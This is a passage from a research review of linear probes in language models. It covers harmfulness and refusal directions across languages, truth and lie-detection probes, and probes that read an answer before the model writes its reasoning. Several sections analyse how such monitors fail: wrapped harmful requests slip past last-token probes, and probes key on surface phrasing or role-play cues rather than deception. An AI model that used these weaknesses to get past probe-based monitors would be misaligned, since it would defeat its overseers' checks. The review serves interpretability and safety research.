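This recovered between 89.8% and 94.5% of the requests that the last-token probes had missed, with fewer false alarms. However, only the harmful requests had a wrapper, so some of the gain could come from detecting the wrapper. Testing harmless requests in the same wrapper would show whether it does.

As with WMDP, many of the low readings may also be correct. A last-token probe trained on plain harmful requests may have learned to predict refusal. If so, it should give a low score whenever wrapping a request makes the model accept it. Comparing the misses with the models' replies would test this. If the probe mainly misses requests that the model goes on to answer, it is predicting the model's behaviour rather than detecting harm.

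### Harm or the appearance of harm

The inversion task separates harm from refusal, but a direction that represents "this sounds dangerous" would pass it too. In *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), probes for malicious requests were at least 98% accurate on examples held out from their training datasets. Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases mostly scored above 95%.

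Wang, Wei and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of the requests but kept their structure, so that a question about how to make a bomb became one about how to make bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When the researchers also rephrased them, the probes correctly accepted 83% to 100%. Evidently, a large part of what the probes detected was phrasing. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe XSTest prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

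Differences in vocabulary can give a probe a high score even when the model is almost untrained. Maruyama and Pace computed harmfulness directions throughout the training of Olmo 3 7B and obtained AUROCs of about 0.9 almost from the first step, when the weights were still nearly random. When they reworded the test prompts to avoid words from the prompts used to compute the directions, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. Scores on the reworded prompts recovered later in training, so the trained model does seem to represent more than vocabulary.

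*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compares probes with classifiers that use only the prompt text. The probes were trained on XSTest, which matches each group of safe prompts with a group of unsafe ones containing the same alarming words, and tested on groups held out from training. On four base models, which had not yet been trained as chat assistants, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.728.

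Tsatsos used base models, which nobody had yet trained to refuse, and gave them the prompts as raw text with no chat template, so a learned refusal is an unlikely explanation for the probes' scores. Base models do have some refusal-related structure, so this is not conclusive. The same probes worked about equally well when Tsatsos applied them unchanged to the models' chat versions, with AUROCs changing by between −0.006 and +0.027.

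On an independent set of prompts, the advantage over the text shrank. This set contained toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful, both from a benchmark called OR-Bench. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier. At their default threshold, they flagged:

- 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts
- 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful
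- 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions, such as a request for tips on staying healthy

The probes distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones that sound harmful, but not nearly well enough to block requests on their own. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests that sound harmful, and 50 of them are. At these rates, a probe would flag 30 to 40 of the harmful requests and about 280 to 400 of the harmless ones, so at best about one flag in eight would be correct. The labels come from the benchmark's automatic moderation, and some of the false alarms may be disputable.

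A threshold chosen on one dataset can also fail on another. Tsatsos set a threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. A badly placed threshold may also partly explain why some of Wang, Wei and colleagues' probes detected almost none of the harmful requests in a new dataset.

### Asking the model to classify the request

Another way to improve a harmfulness probe is to ask the model to classify the request, then probe the model's state at the end of that instruction. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested what makes this work. After the user's message, they added an instruction to begin the reply with "Input is" followed by a class. In one version the classes were "malicious" and "benign", and in another they were "A" and "B", with the letters left unexplained.

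They fitted a logistic probe for each version and tested it on datasets it was not trained on. The table shows how many points (hundredths of AUROC) each addition gained over no addition, averaged over nine datasets of malicious inputs.

| Text added after the request | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| An instruction to read carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
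| Classify by grammar | +2.00 | +0.85 | +2.33 |
| Classify by length | −1.56 | +1.22 | +3.09 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

On Llama and Gemma, the unexplained letters did about as well as the meaningful classes. The gain on Qwen was small, partly because its probe already scored close to the maximum. David and Fomin conclude that asking the model to classify improves the ranking and that the stated criterion matters little.

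The next token is unlikely to explain the gain, because the reply begins with "Input" whichever class the model chooses, as in Jang and colleagues' sentence format. But asking Gemma to classify requests by length helped almost as much as asking whether they were malicious, so it would be a stretch to say that the instruction makes the model express a judgment of harm. The instruction may simply make the hidden states from different datasets more alike. On Gemma, it raised average AUROC from 0.74 to 0.93 for probes tested on a source they had not been trained on.

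The named classes did have an advantage at a strict threshold that allows 1% false alarms, which is closer to how a monitor would operate. David and Fomin do not claim that their probes read true harmfulness, and cite the results of Wang, Wei and colleagues as the reason. They also did not take a probe trained on one version and apply it unchanged to another. Jang and colleagues' safety probe failed that test when the question was negated.

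## Refusal, truth and deception probes in other languages

Translating a prompt replaces all of its words, and usually those of the reply as well. If a probe fitted only on English prompts still works when the model is about to answer in Thai, it can't depend on the specific token "Sorry" or "No". It could still depend on a signal, shared between languages, that an apology or a "no" is coming. Because translation preserves meaning, a harmful request still calls for a refusal, so harm, the decision to refuse and the plan to apologise still occur together.

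English answer words may still be present inside the model when a request is in another language. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it replies. Given requests in languages such as Hindi and Tamil, it reasoned mostly in English script, and by layer 9 of 19 the logit lens showed words such as "unfortunately" and "harmful". The logit lens may overstate the role of English, though. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compares it with a probe that identifies languages from hidden states. On the same states, the probe found less English and more of the language the task required.

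### Nearly parallel refusal directions

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. They computed a refusal direction from the prompts in each language, as Arditi and colleagues had done in English, and found that the directions were nearly parallel. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity peaked around layer 12. Interventions derived from one language also affected refusal in the others.

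Wang and colleagues chose each direction partly by its effect on the first token of the reply, using a separate list of refusal openings for each language. The similarity between the directions therefore can't come from a single English word, though it may well reflect that the replies would all open with an apology. They also left out harmful prompts that the model was unlikely to refuse in the given language, so the similarity applies to cases where refusal was likely.

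Another possibility is that the directions track topic. The harmful and harmless prompts come from different datasets, and translation preserves the difference in subject matter. Kompella and Mahajan have better evidence on this point because they paired each harmful prompt with a closely matched harmless one. At layer 11, the cosine similarity between harm directions was about 0.90 for English and an Indian language, and 0.95 for two Indian languages. Layer 11 was also where a classifier was least able to identify the prompt's language from the hidden states. Its accuracy was 99.6% at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, and guessing would give 17%.

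Adding this harm direction throughout the reply made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests in Indian languages that it would otherwise have answered. Adding a random direction of the same length made it refuse about 13%. The model therefore seems to share a representation of harm across these languages, and not only a representation of an upcoming apology.

### Poorer clusters and lower scores

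Wang and colleagues also found that hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts form less distinct clusters outside English. They consider this a key reason why models answer more harmful requests in other languages. Their measure is the silhouette score. If a is a prompt's average distance from prompts of its own class and b is its average distance from prompts of the other class, then

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

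The average over all prompts is near 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. These are the figures for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Language | Silhouette score | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.496 | 1.9% |
| German | 0.218 | 3.5% |
| Thai | 0.241 | 10.0% |
| Chinese | 0.227 | 11.9% |
| Yoruba | 0.317 | 82.9% |

English stands out, but the score predicts behaviour poorly in the other languages. Yoruba has better clusters than German, yet the model answered most harmful requests in Yoruba and very few in German.

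A probe can also separate harmful from harmless prompts perfectly when the silhouette score is low, because variation unrelated to harm lowers the score without affecting the probe. Suppose two harmful prompts have hidden states (1, 5) and (1, −5), and two harmless ones have (−1, 5) and (−1, −5). A probe that reads the first coordinate separates them perfectly. But each state is 10 units from the other member of its class and on average only 6.1 from the opposite class, so the silhouette score is (6.1 − 10) / 10 = −0.39.

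Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, computed a direction from ten languages with plenty of training data and applied it unchanged in 23 languages on three models. Average refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in those ten languages to 43.9% in six languages with little data, such as Khmer and Swahili. The direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages, including several where the model refused few harmful requests.

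This is some of the best evidence that such a direction reads more than a coming refusal. In the six low-resource languages, the models refused 43.9% of harmful requests and 9.8% of harmless ones. A probe that read only whether a refusal was coming would score every refused request above every answered one and tie the rest, so its AUROC would be

0.5 + (0.439 − 0.098) / 2 ≈ 0.67

A probe could exceed this figure by detecting how close the model is to refusing, even when it answers. The result is therefore evidence against the probe being a simple refusal detector, but it doesn't rule out every signal related to refusal.

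The harmful prompts also scored lower on average in low-resource languages, so a threshold set on high-resource languages could miss many of them. Aziz and colleagues found that resetting the threshold with one or two examples of each class in the new language often helped.

### Languages where the English direction fits badly

*Minionese* (2026) considers two kinds of failure. A model may not detect the harm in a request, or it may detect the harm and still not refuse. Aziz and colleagues mostly found the second kind. Two other studies of languages with little training data found a weaker match with English.

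In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiments of Wang and colleagues in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B. The model answered 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Ivanova compared the refusal directions at layer 30, where only the Belarusian direction was nearly parallel to the English one and the Bashkir direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the English one. The silhouette scores fell from 0.356 in English to 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir.

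Part of the mismatch comes from comparing every language at the same layer. The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction around layers 20 to 25. These two directions may also capture little about refusal, since the model refused only about one in eight harmful requests in Bashkir and one in twelve in Tajik. Ivanova concludes that neither direction reliably affects refusal in any language tested, which seems too strong, because the Tajik direction had a clear effect in Belarusian. The prompts were machine translations, and Ivanova is least confident in the checks on the Bashkir ones. If a translation lost what made a request harmful, the model would refuse less often and the measured direction would be weaker.

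Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, applied English safety probes and directions to Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations and also wrote versions adapted to local culture. Let r_E be the average English state for harmful prompts minus the average for safe ones, and r_L the same difference in another language. The share of the English signal that the other language retains is

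(r_L · r_E) / (r_E · r_E)

The share would be 100% if the differences were identical. At layer 16, the share for direct translations was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, and negative in six. It was 27% for Swahili in a Llama model. The share also falls if r_L points the same way as r_E but is shorter. However, most of the cosines were close to zero, so the directions did differ.

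These results are hard to reconcile with those of Aziz and colleagues, who also tested Amharic and Swahili on Llama and Qwen models. A low cosine can go with a high AUROC if the hidden states vary little along the probe's direction, but that can't explain the negative values, which mean that harmful prompts scored lower on average than safe ones. The choice of direction, layer and prompts may explain more. Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages, whereas Oppong and colleagues used only English. Aziz and colleagues also chose the layer in each model where the direction mattered most for refusal (layer 10 in Llama), and their harmful and harmless prompts differ considerably in topic.

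The models may also have processed some of the African-language prompts poorly. Their replies in Twi often repeated or copied the prompt, and their tokenisers split Amharic into many fragments. Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and accept that this fragmentation probably distorts the directions. A bad fit with the English direction may therefore be a language problem rather than a safety problem.

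### What a probe can read and what the model answers

*Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to answer TRUE or FALSE to the same 1,500 claims in eight languages. One claim was that Colorado shares a border with Wyoming. The table compares the AUROC of the models' preference between those two words with that of a logistic truth probe at the answer position.

| Models and languages | Model's answer | Probe |
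|---|---|---|
| All eight models, English | 0.870 | 0.935 |
| All eight models, seven other languages | 0.823 | 0.910 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, seven other languages | 0.740 | 0.893 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Arabic | 0.523 | 0.871 |

The small Llama model's answers in Arabic are barely better than guesses, so a probe that only copied the coming answer would also barely beat guessing. Averaged over the models, answers are 0.046 worse in other languages than in English. Ahmad and colleagues attribute 0.026 of this gap to weaker information in the hidden states, because the probe also does worse in other languages, and 0.021 to the models making less use of the information they have.

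However, they fitted a new probe for each language, so the table doesn't show that an English probe would work in Arabic. The answer words also stayed in English, so some of the models' difficulty may come from having to answer an Arabic question with an English word. Nearly three-quarters of the claims concern twin cities, shared borders or official languages, so a probe might learn that certain names appear more often in true claims, and translation would preserve that shortcut. A wording-only floor of the kind Garg proposes would measure how much the shortcut helps the probe.

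A second experiment avoids much of this problem because it uses the model's own output layer instead of a probe. Ahmad and colleagues moved the hidden states for each language towards their English form at up to three layers:

h′ = (h − μ_L)R + μ_E

Here μ_L and μ_E are the average states in each language, and R is a rotation that best matches the same claims across the two languages. The researchers used truth labels only to choose the layers. On new claims, the Llama model's AUROC in Arabic rose from 0.523 to 0.841, and the average outside English rose from 0.823 to 0.859. When they fitted R to randomly paired claims instead, the models did worse than with no correction.

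A rotation can't add information about a new claim, so the Arabic states must already have held something that the rest of the model could use. For example, if truth lies along the second coordinate in Arabic and the output layer reads only the first, a 90-degree rotation would correct the answer. A frozen English probe could fail for the same reason in a language where a refitted one succeeds.

A failure in another language can also come from a tokeniser error. The tokeniser that Ahmad and colleagues first used for DeepSeek-67B deleted all non-Latin text, which made every Chinese prompt identical. Fixing the error raised the model's score in Chinese from 0.501 to 0.855.

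### One direction for "not"

Probes that fail on negated statements in English may fail for the same reason in other languages. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, computed a negation direction by subtracting a model's average internal state for affirmative sentences from its average for otherwise identical negated ones. Adding this direction while the model read a sentence to translate often made the translation negative, and subtracting it often removed a negation.

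A direction computed from English also worked in French, Vietnamese and Chinese. Across six models and all four languages, it added a negation in 48% to 100% of cases and removed one in 77% to 99%, while random directions typically had no effect. Directions computed from different languages had cosine similarities of 0.48 to 0.82. The direction also affected negation expressed without the word "not". In 44 cases, a model had translated a negated Chinese sentence with a word such as "unwilling", and subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68% of them.

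If a model uses the same representation of negation across languages, a probe that ranks negated English statements backwards will probably do the same in French, and testing it in ten languages will add little to testing it in one. But a repair fitted on English might also work in the other languages.

Whether it does depends on more than the direction that Nguyen and colleagues found. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. A simple model of the hidden state, with vectors g, n and p, is

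h = τg + sn + τsp

Here g and p lie along the general and polarity-dependent truth directions of Bürger and colleagues, and n represents negation itself. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the average negated state minus the average affirmative one is −2n. Adding a multiple of n to every negated statement leaves their ranking unchanged, so if a probe ranks them backwards, the cause is p. Nguyen and colleagues used sentences such as "We will finish the chapter tonight", which have no known truth value, so their data can't be used to test whether languages share p. That test would require true and false statements, both affirmative and negated, in each language. Their results also come only from translation and mainly concern explicit negation of verbs.

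### A perfect score for lies in four languages

Deception probes have been tested less across languages. Natarajan and colleagues ran all their experiments in English and left other languages as an open question. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) collected honest answers and lies about capital cities from Qwen2.5-1.5B in five languages. Nyoma described each hidden state by its cosine similarities to the states for 48 neutral English prompts, then fitted a logistic probe to these similarities using only the English examples. The probe's AUROC was 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German.

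The test covers one kind of fact and one small model, and Nyoma's other probe experiments used only 12 facts per subject or 24 in all. Luck is not the main worry, though, because even with 12 lies and 12 honest answers, a random ordering would rank every lie above every honest answer only once in about 2.7 million tries.

The bigger problem is that every lie followed an invitation to play a fiction game in which the model had to say something false, while every honest answer followed a plain question. Translating the prompts preserves this difference, so a probe that detected only the role-play would also score 1.000 in all five languages. Jayabahu's ally trials have a similar problem, because the truth and the prescribed answer coincide on them.

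Nyoma padded the honest prompts with neutral filler and the scores stayed at 1.000, which rules out prompt length as the explanation. But only the honest prompts contained filler, so the probe could have used it to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. A better control would use the same role-play and have the model state the true capital in character.

Nyoma also trained probes on lies from the role-play and tested them on lies from a bluffing game, and vice versa. The average AUROC was 0.873 within one model family and 0.821 between families. Nyoma takes this as evidence that the signal isn't an artefact of one template. The result does make exact wording an unlikely explanation, but both templates tell the model to make someone believe or accept something false, so the probes may be detecting that instruction. Transfer between model families was also fragile. With the role-play template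 alone, padding the honest prompts lowered the AUROC from 0.96 to nearly 0 for transfer from Qwen to Phi-3.

Steering with the deception direction failed both ways. Adding it to honest runs didn't produce a plausible false answer for any of eight facts. Nyoma had first counted all eight as successes by accepting any reply that lacked the correct word, including "Harmony" in place of Mercury. Subtracting the direction from lies didn't restore the truth for any of the facts either. A direction can predict lying without causing it, so the failure doesn't refute the probe, but it also gives no reason to think the probe reads a commitment to deceive.

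## Probes that predict the final answer before it is written

If a model writes several sentences of reasoning before it answers, a probe applied before that reasoning can't be detecting "Yes" or "B" as the next word. Such probes often predict the final answer very well. But their accuracy may reflect a judgment about the question, or a tendency that usually determines the answer, even if the model hasn't yet settled on a reply.

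### Before any written reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four kinds of yes/no question, such as whether a sentence about a footballer is plausible. The prompt lists "yes" and "no" as options A and B in random order and ends with "Let's think step by step:". The probe reads the hidden state at that final colon. It uses the difference between the mean hidden states for prompts the model eventually answers "yes" and those it answers "no", whichever letter stood for each.

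The probe's AUROC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. To test how far the answers depended on the reasoning, Cox and colleagues also took 50 correct answers from each combination and replaced the model's reasoning with either three dots or an edited version that implied the opposite answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
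|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausible sports sentences | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The models were right on only 67% to 88% of the anachronism questions, so a probe that detected only the correct answer would fall well short of 0.988. This probe must also be picking up something that predicts the models' mistakes, perhaps how odd each sentence is to the model.

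But misleading reasoning changed more than half of each model's anachronism answers, so an AUROC near 1 is not enough to show that a model has committed to an answer. The weak probe results on logical deduction are also ambiguous. The models still gave most of their correct answers there without any reasoning, so they may have been able to work them out from the prompt in a way that the probe missed.

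### Steering against control vectors

Cox and colleagues then added the probe's direction to the hidden state at every token the model generated, to push the model from correct answers towards the opposite ones. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, an abstract of the same work, reports that this flipped over 50% of answers. That figure means little by itself, because a model disrupted enough to guess at random would also flip about half of its yes/no answers.

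They therefore compared the results with control vectors, random directions of the same length at right angles to the probe's direction. At high strengths, the controls' flip rate generally levelled off at about 50%. The probe's direction flipped more answers than the controls for every model and task, most clearly in the two largest models, where the controls had less effect. The control runs also included questions that the model had originally got wrong. Those answers are probably easier to flip, so the comparison may understate the effect of the probe's direction.

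Some steered models invented facts to support their new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Cox and colleagues take such coherent falsehoods as evidence that steering changed the answer without destroying the model's ability to reason. However, they had another model classify a sample of 200 steered replies, and it found that 108 contained both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow, which looks more like general confusion.

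The steering also continued while the model wrote its answer, so part of the effect may come from making the word "yes" or "no" more likely. Stopping the steering when the reasoning ended would have tested this. Still, when Cox and colleagues applied the unembedding to the directions, the readable words included "impossible" for anachronisms and "unacceptable" for social questions. These words fit a judgment about the sentence better than a choice between answer options.

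The results were weaker in the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B. Its probe exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even on that task, steering flipped barely more answers than the control vectors did. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models work out more of their answers in the written reasoning.

### Refusal at the first thinking token

Reasoning models may settle earlier on whether to refuse. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, a probe predicted refusal from the first token of written reasoning with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95 on four reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-20B. A classifier given only that token's text performed close to chance, so the word itself doesn't explain the result. Probes on the prompt performed poorly for most of the prompt and much better near the end.

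However, this control does not account for the wording of the prompt. A baseline that uses only the prompt's wording, like the one Garg proposes, would show how much of the prediction comes from the type of request alone.

Resampling gives better evidence that something is settled early. The researchers cut each piece of reasoning after 20% of its length and sampled eight final replies from that point. If a share q of the replies are refusals, their measure of disagreement is

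4q(1 − q)

This score is 0 when all eight replies agree and 1 when they split evenly. Fair coin flips would average 0.875, but all four models averaged less than 0.2. An average of 0.2 would be expected if the rarer outcome had about a 6% chance in each reply.

In 15% to 34% of samples, the reasoning swung between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance, but 71% to 92% of those swings had no statistically significant effect on the final reply.

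*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes a different pattern in some reasoning models, where a probe's refusal score stays high throughout the reasoning and drops sharply in the last few tokens before the reply. Anyone relying on the earlier score would wrongly expect the model to refuse. However, the researchers trained this probe to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from replies to ordinary chat, so it may partly detect harm, which a model can still recognise while moving towards compliance.

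### A choice that nobody has made yet

A model's hidden states depend only on the text so far. If the same prompt sometimes leads to a refusal and sometimes to an answer, the hidden state at the end of the prompt is the same in both cases, so a probe there cannot tell them apart, no matter how much training data it has. It can only learn which prompts usually lead to refusal.

That can still produce an impressive score. Suppose a model refuses half of a set of prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The best possible probe gives every prompt in the first half the same high score and every prompt in the second half the same low score. Then 90% of refusals have the high score and 90% of compliant replies have the low one. Counting ties as half,

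AUROC = 0.9 × 0.9 + ½(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.90

The probe scores 0.90 even though the model hasn't settled a single reply before it starts writing.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, used a guessing game to test the extreme case, in which the model has no good reason to prefer any answer. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B saw ten numbered options and an instruction to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Later, the user asked which option the model had chosen. The argument runs as follows:

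1. The experiment's software wrote "DONE" and the intermediate turns, so every repetition of a game had exactly the same text.
2. The same text produces the same hidden states. Nothing inside the model could differ between a game in which it "chose" option 3 and one in which it "chose" option 7.
3. The models could still have made one choice that was the same every time, but then their later answers should have concentrated on it. Instead, the answers spread over the ten options.

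A model might also hold a choice and be bad at reporting it. Shkolnikov therefore added a condition in which the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8. The models then assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%. When Shkolnikov let a model sample a choice and added it to the conversation, later answers matched it about 99% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because a model may report a written choice more easily than one held only in its hidden states.

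Shkolnikov uses "deferred commitment" to mean the mistake of inferring an earlier choice from a later report. In five guessing games described in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026), ChatGPT always claimed to have picked a number. When asked for it at the end, it made one up four times and once said it had forgotten. Such reports would be poor labels for training a commitment probe.

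### Where reasoning settles the answer

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines commitment without using a probe. It tracks the model's relative preference among the permitted answers as the text grows. The commitment time is the first position, before the text reveals the answer, at which the eventual answer ranks first by a sufficient margin and stays first. The lead is the number of tokens between that position and the visible answer. Researchers can then test whether a probe detects commitment.

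Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured something similar in three reasoning models. They cut off the reasoning after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. Confidence in the final answer often jumped sharply from one sentence to the next. On average, this jump came nearer the middle of the reasoning than the end. Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of the reasoning tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%.

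The reasoning before the jump affected the answer much more than the reasoning after it. In GPT-OSS-20B, changing 20% of the numbers before the jump left the answer unchanged in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when the same share was changed after it.

This need not conflict with probes that predict answers before any reasoning, because the two experiments cover different questions. Scalena and colleagues left out cases in which the model answered correctly without reasoning, while Cox and colleagues included many, and reasoning hardly helped on their social questions. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) also found that difficulty mattered. Probes on DeepSeek-R1 could identify its final answer early on MMLU exam questions, but the answer became identifiable much more gradually on the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond.

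### The candidate about to be named

Once the model begins reasoning, the next word can again confound the results, because a probe placed just before the model names a candidate answer may detect only that name. Han and colleagues measured this by fitting two probes to the same hidden states, one to predict the candidate about to appear and one to predict the final answer.

They used synthetic puzzles in which chains of rules lead to one of several candidates. In the main analysis, they kept only the puzzles that the model solved and read the token just before the reasoning first named a wrong candidate, so the next name always differed from the final answer. They also required that the right candidate had not yet appeared.

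The two targets have different chance levels. With K candidates, a guess at the final answer is right 1/K of the time. A guess at the next name has a chance of 1/(K − 1), because a probe could learn that the right candidate never comes next. The emission gap compares how far each probe beats chance:

gap = (next-name accuracy − chance) − (final-answer accuracy − chance)

For Qwen3.5-4B, the reported figures give

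(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) = 0.732 − 0.035 = 0.697

Han and colleagues report 0.696, and the difference is small enough that it could come from rounding. For Llama-3.1-8B, the calculation is (0.867 − 0.244) − (0.240 − 0.192) = 0.575. In both models, probes predict the upcoming name well but the final answer only slightly better than chance.

The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. These are the probe's accuracies for Qwen3.5-4B around the first mention of the answer in the conclusion:

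| Position | Accuracy for the final answer |
|---|---|
| 16 tokens before | 0.182 |
| 4 tokens before | 0.393 |
| 1 token before | 0.857 |
| 2 tokens after | 0.389 |

A researcher who probed only the token before the answer would get 86% accuracy and might conclude that the probe had detected the model's decision.

Probing a middle layer doesn't solve this problem, although it made Yes/No probes more robust to reversed questions. At layer 20 of 32, the probe already identified the next name with 90.6% accuracy, but the final answer with only 21.2%. At layer 16, it could identify neither.

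Low accuracy for the final answer could also mean that the probe was too weak to find it. To check this, Han and colleagues added the model's representation of the correct candidate to each hidden state and refitted the probe. Accuracy was 0.975 with the representation added at full strength, 0.317 at one tenth and 0.249 at one thirtieth, compared with 0.221 with nothing added. The probe could therefore detect quite a faint signal of this form, but the model may encode its answer in some other form, which this check would miss.

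But the model may not have had an answer yet. Llama-3.1-8B solved these puzzles no better than chance without written reasoning, and a probe at the end of Qwen3.5-4B's prompt was also at chance. In that case, the final-answer probe correctly found almost nothing. The risk is that a probe trained where the next name is also the final answer may detect only the upcoming name, not the model's decision. Freezing such a probe and applying it just before a rejected candidate would test this directly.

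In an exploratory experiment, Han and colleagues also replaced the layer-20 hidden state before one candidate's name with the state before another's. The model then wrote the other name in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. The state before a name evidently controls which name the model writes there, but this test gives no evidence that it controls the model's conclusion.

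### A case where the final answer dominates

Han and colleagues found the reverse when they tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with thinking mode on, this time using a probe that could combine hidden states from all the reasoning so far. They tested the probe wherever the next option letter in the reasoning differed from the final answer, and it did better at predicting the final answer. Compared with always guessing the most common letter, its accuracy was 0.628 higher for the final answer and 0.230 higher for the next letter.

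The final-answer probe followed the model's own answer. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the letter the model chose 79.8% of the time and the correct letter only 11.5% of the time. It also beat the baseline by 0.402 at positions where the reasoning had not yet mentioned any letter, so it wasn't just copying earlier text.

The final answer stays the same throughout the reasoning, while the next mention keeps changing. Even guessing the best single letter for each question would predict the next mention correctly only 57.7% of the time. The difference between 0.230 and 0.628 therefore doesn't measure how much the model stores about each target.

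Han and colleagues could not identify what reverses the order, because they had changed the model, task, positions and probe together. The model alone is unlikely to be the reason, because Qwen3.5-4B, which had shown the large gap on the puzzles, also showed a 0.356 advantage for the final answer at layer 19 in an exploratory run on MMLU. To complete the comparison, Han and colleagues tried the new kind of probe on the puzzles, but the next-mention probes did not train reliably.

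Difficulty is a plausible explanation. A model can answer many exam questions from memory, so it may represent a likely answer long before it finishes reasoning, but it has to work out the answers to the puzzles. Even on MMLU, an answer that a probe can read early may be only the leading candidate at that point.

### How a written answer shapes the next one

After a model writes an answer, that answer becomes part of the text and can influence later replies. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured this effect in 22 models by inserting "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply to one question and then asking another about the same thing. For example, "Is chess a sport?" might come before "Is chess physically demanding?" The two versions of each conversation differ in exactly one token.

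Armstrong defines the coupling between two questions as

κ = log-odds of "Yes" after a first "Yes" − log-odds of "Yes" after a first "No"

If the log-odds of a second "Yes" are 1.2 after a first "Yes" and 0.4 after a first "No", the coupling is 0.8, and changing the first answer from "No" to "Yes" raises the chance of a second "Yes" from about 60% to 77%. A negative coupling means that a first "Yes" makes a second "Yes" less likely.

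The hidden states at the first answer also differ. Subtracting the state for "No" from the state for "Yes" gives what Armstrong calls the commitment direction, d. This direction reflects an answer already in the text, so it doesn't show whether the model had settled on that answer beforehand.

Averaging d over questions on other topics and scaling the result to length 1 gives a shared direction g. Each question's direction then splits into a shared part and a question-specific remainder:

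d = (d · g)g + remainder

Armstrong added these parts to the hidden state at the inserted "No" and measured how much of the coupling each reproduced. In the instruction-tuned models, all of d reproduced 13% to 87% of the coupling, depending on the model, and the question-specific remainder only −3% to 16%. Removing the shared direction across a band of layers left at most 17% of the coupling in every model, while removing a random direction left most of it.

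Much of the effect therefore seems to come simply from having answered "Yes" or "No", and little from what the question was about. The shared direction also partly encodes the model's general tendency to say yes. Removing this direction reversed 34% of answers to single questions in Qwen3-4B and 40% in Qwen3-1.7B, even when Armstrong left the first token of the prompt untouched to limit side effects.

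The direction also does not always push later answers the same way. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 was prompted to answer as a member of the public taking a survey, a push towards "Yes" along the direction made "Yes" less likely for 96% of the questions. Only 12% of question pairs had positive coupling under that system prompt, compared with 81% under one describing a helpful assistant. A probe could therefore read the earlier answer correctly under both prompts and still give the wrong idea of how that answer would affect the next one.

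This matters for deception probes that read a follow-up question such as "Did you lie?", because the model's earlier reply is still in the conversation. Inserting both possible replies, as Armstrong does, would show how much of such a probe's score depends on that reply. Armstrong tested only inserted one-word answers, so the effect could differ in size for longer replies or answers the model writes itself.

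## What steering and ablation add

Steering and ablation can show whether a direction affects the reply, which a probe's accuracy cannot. But an effect on the reply doesn't establish an effect on the decision, because a direction can make "Yes" more likely without changing the model's judgment.

### Steering can push the answer token directly

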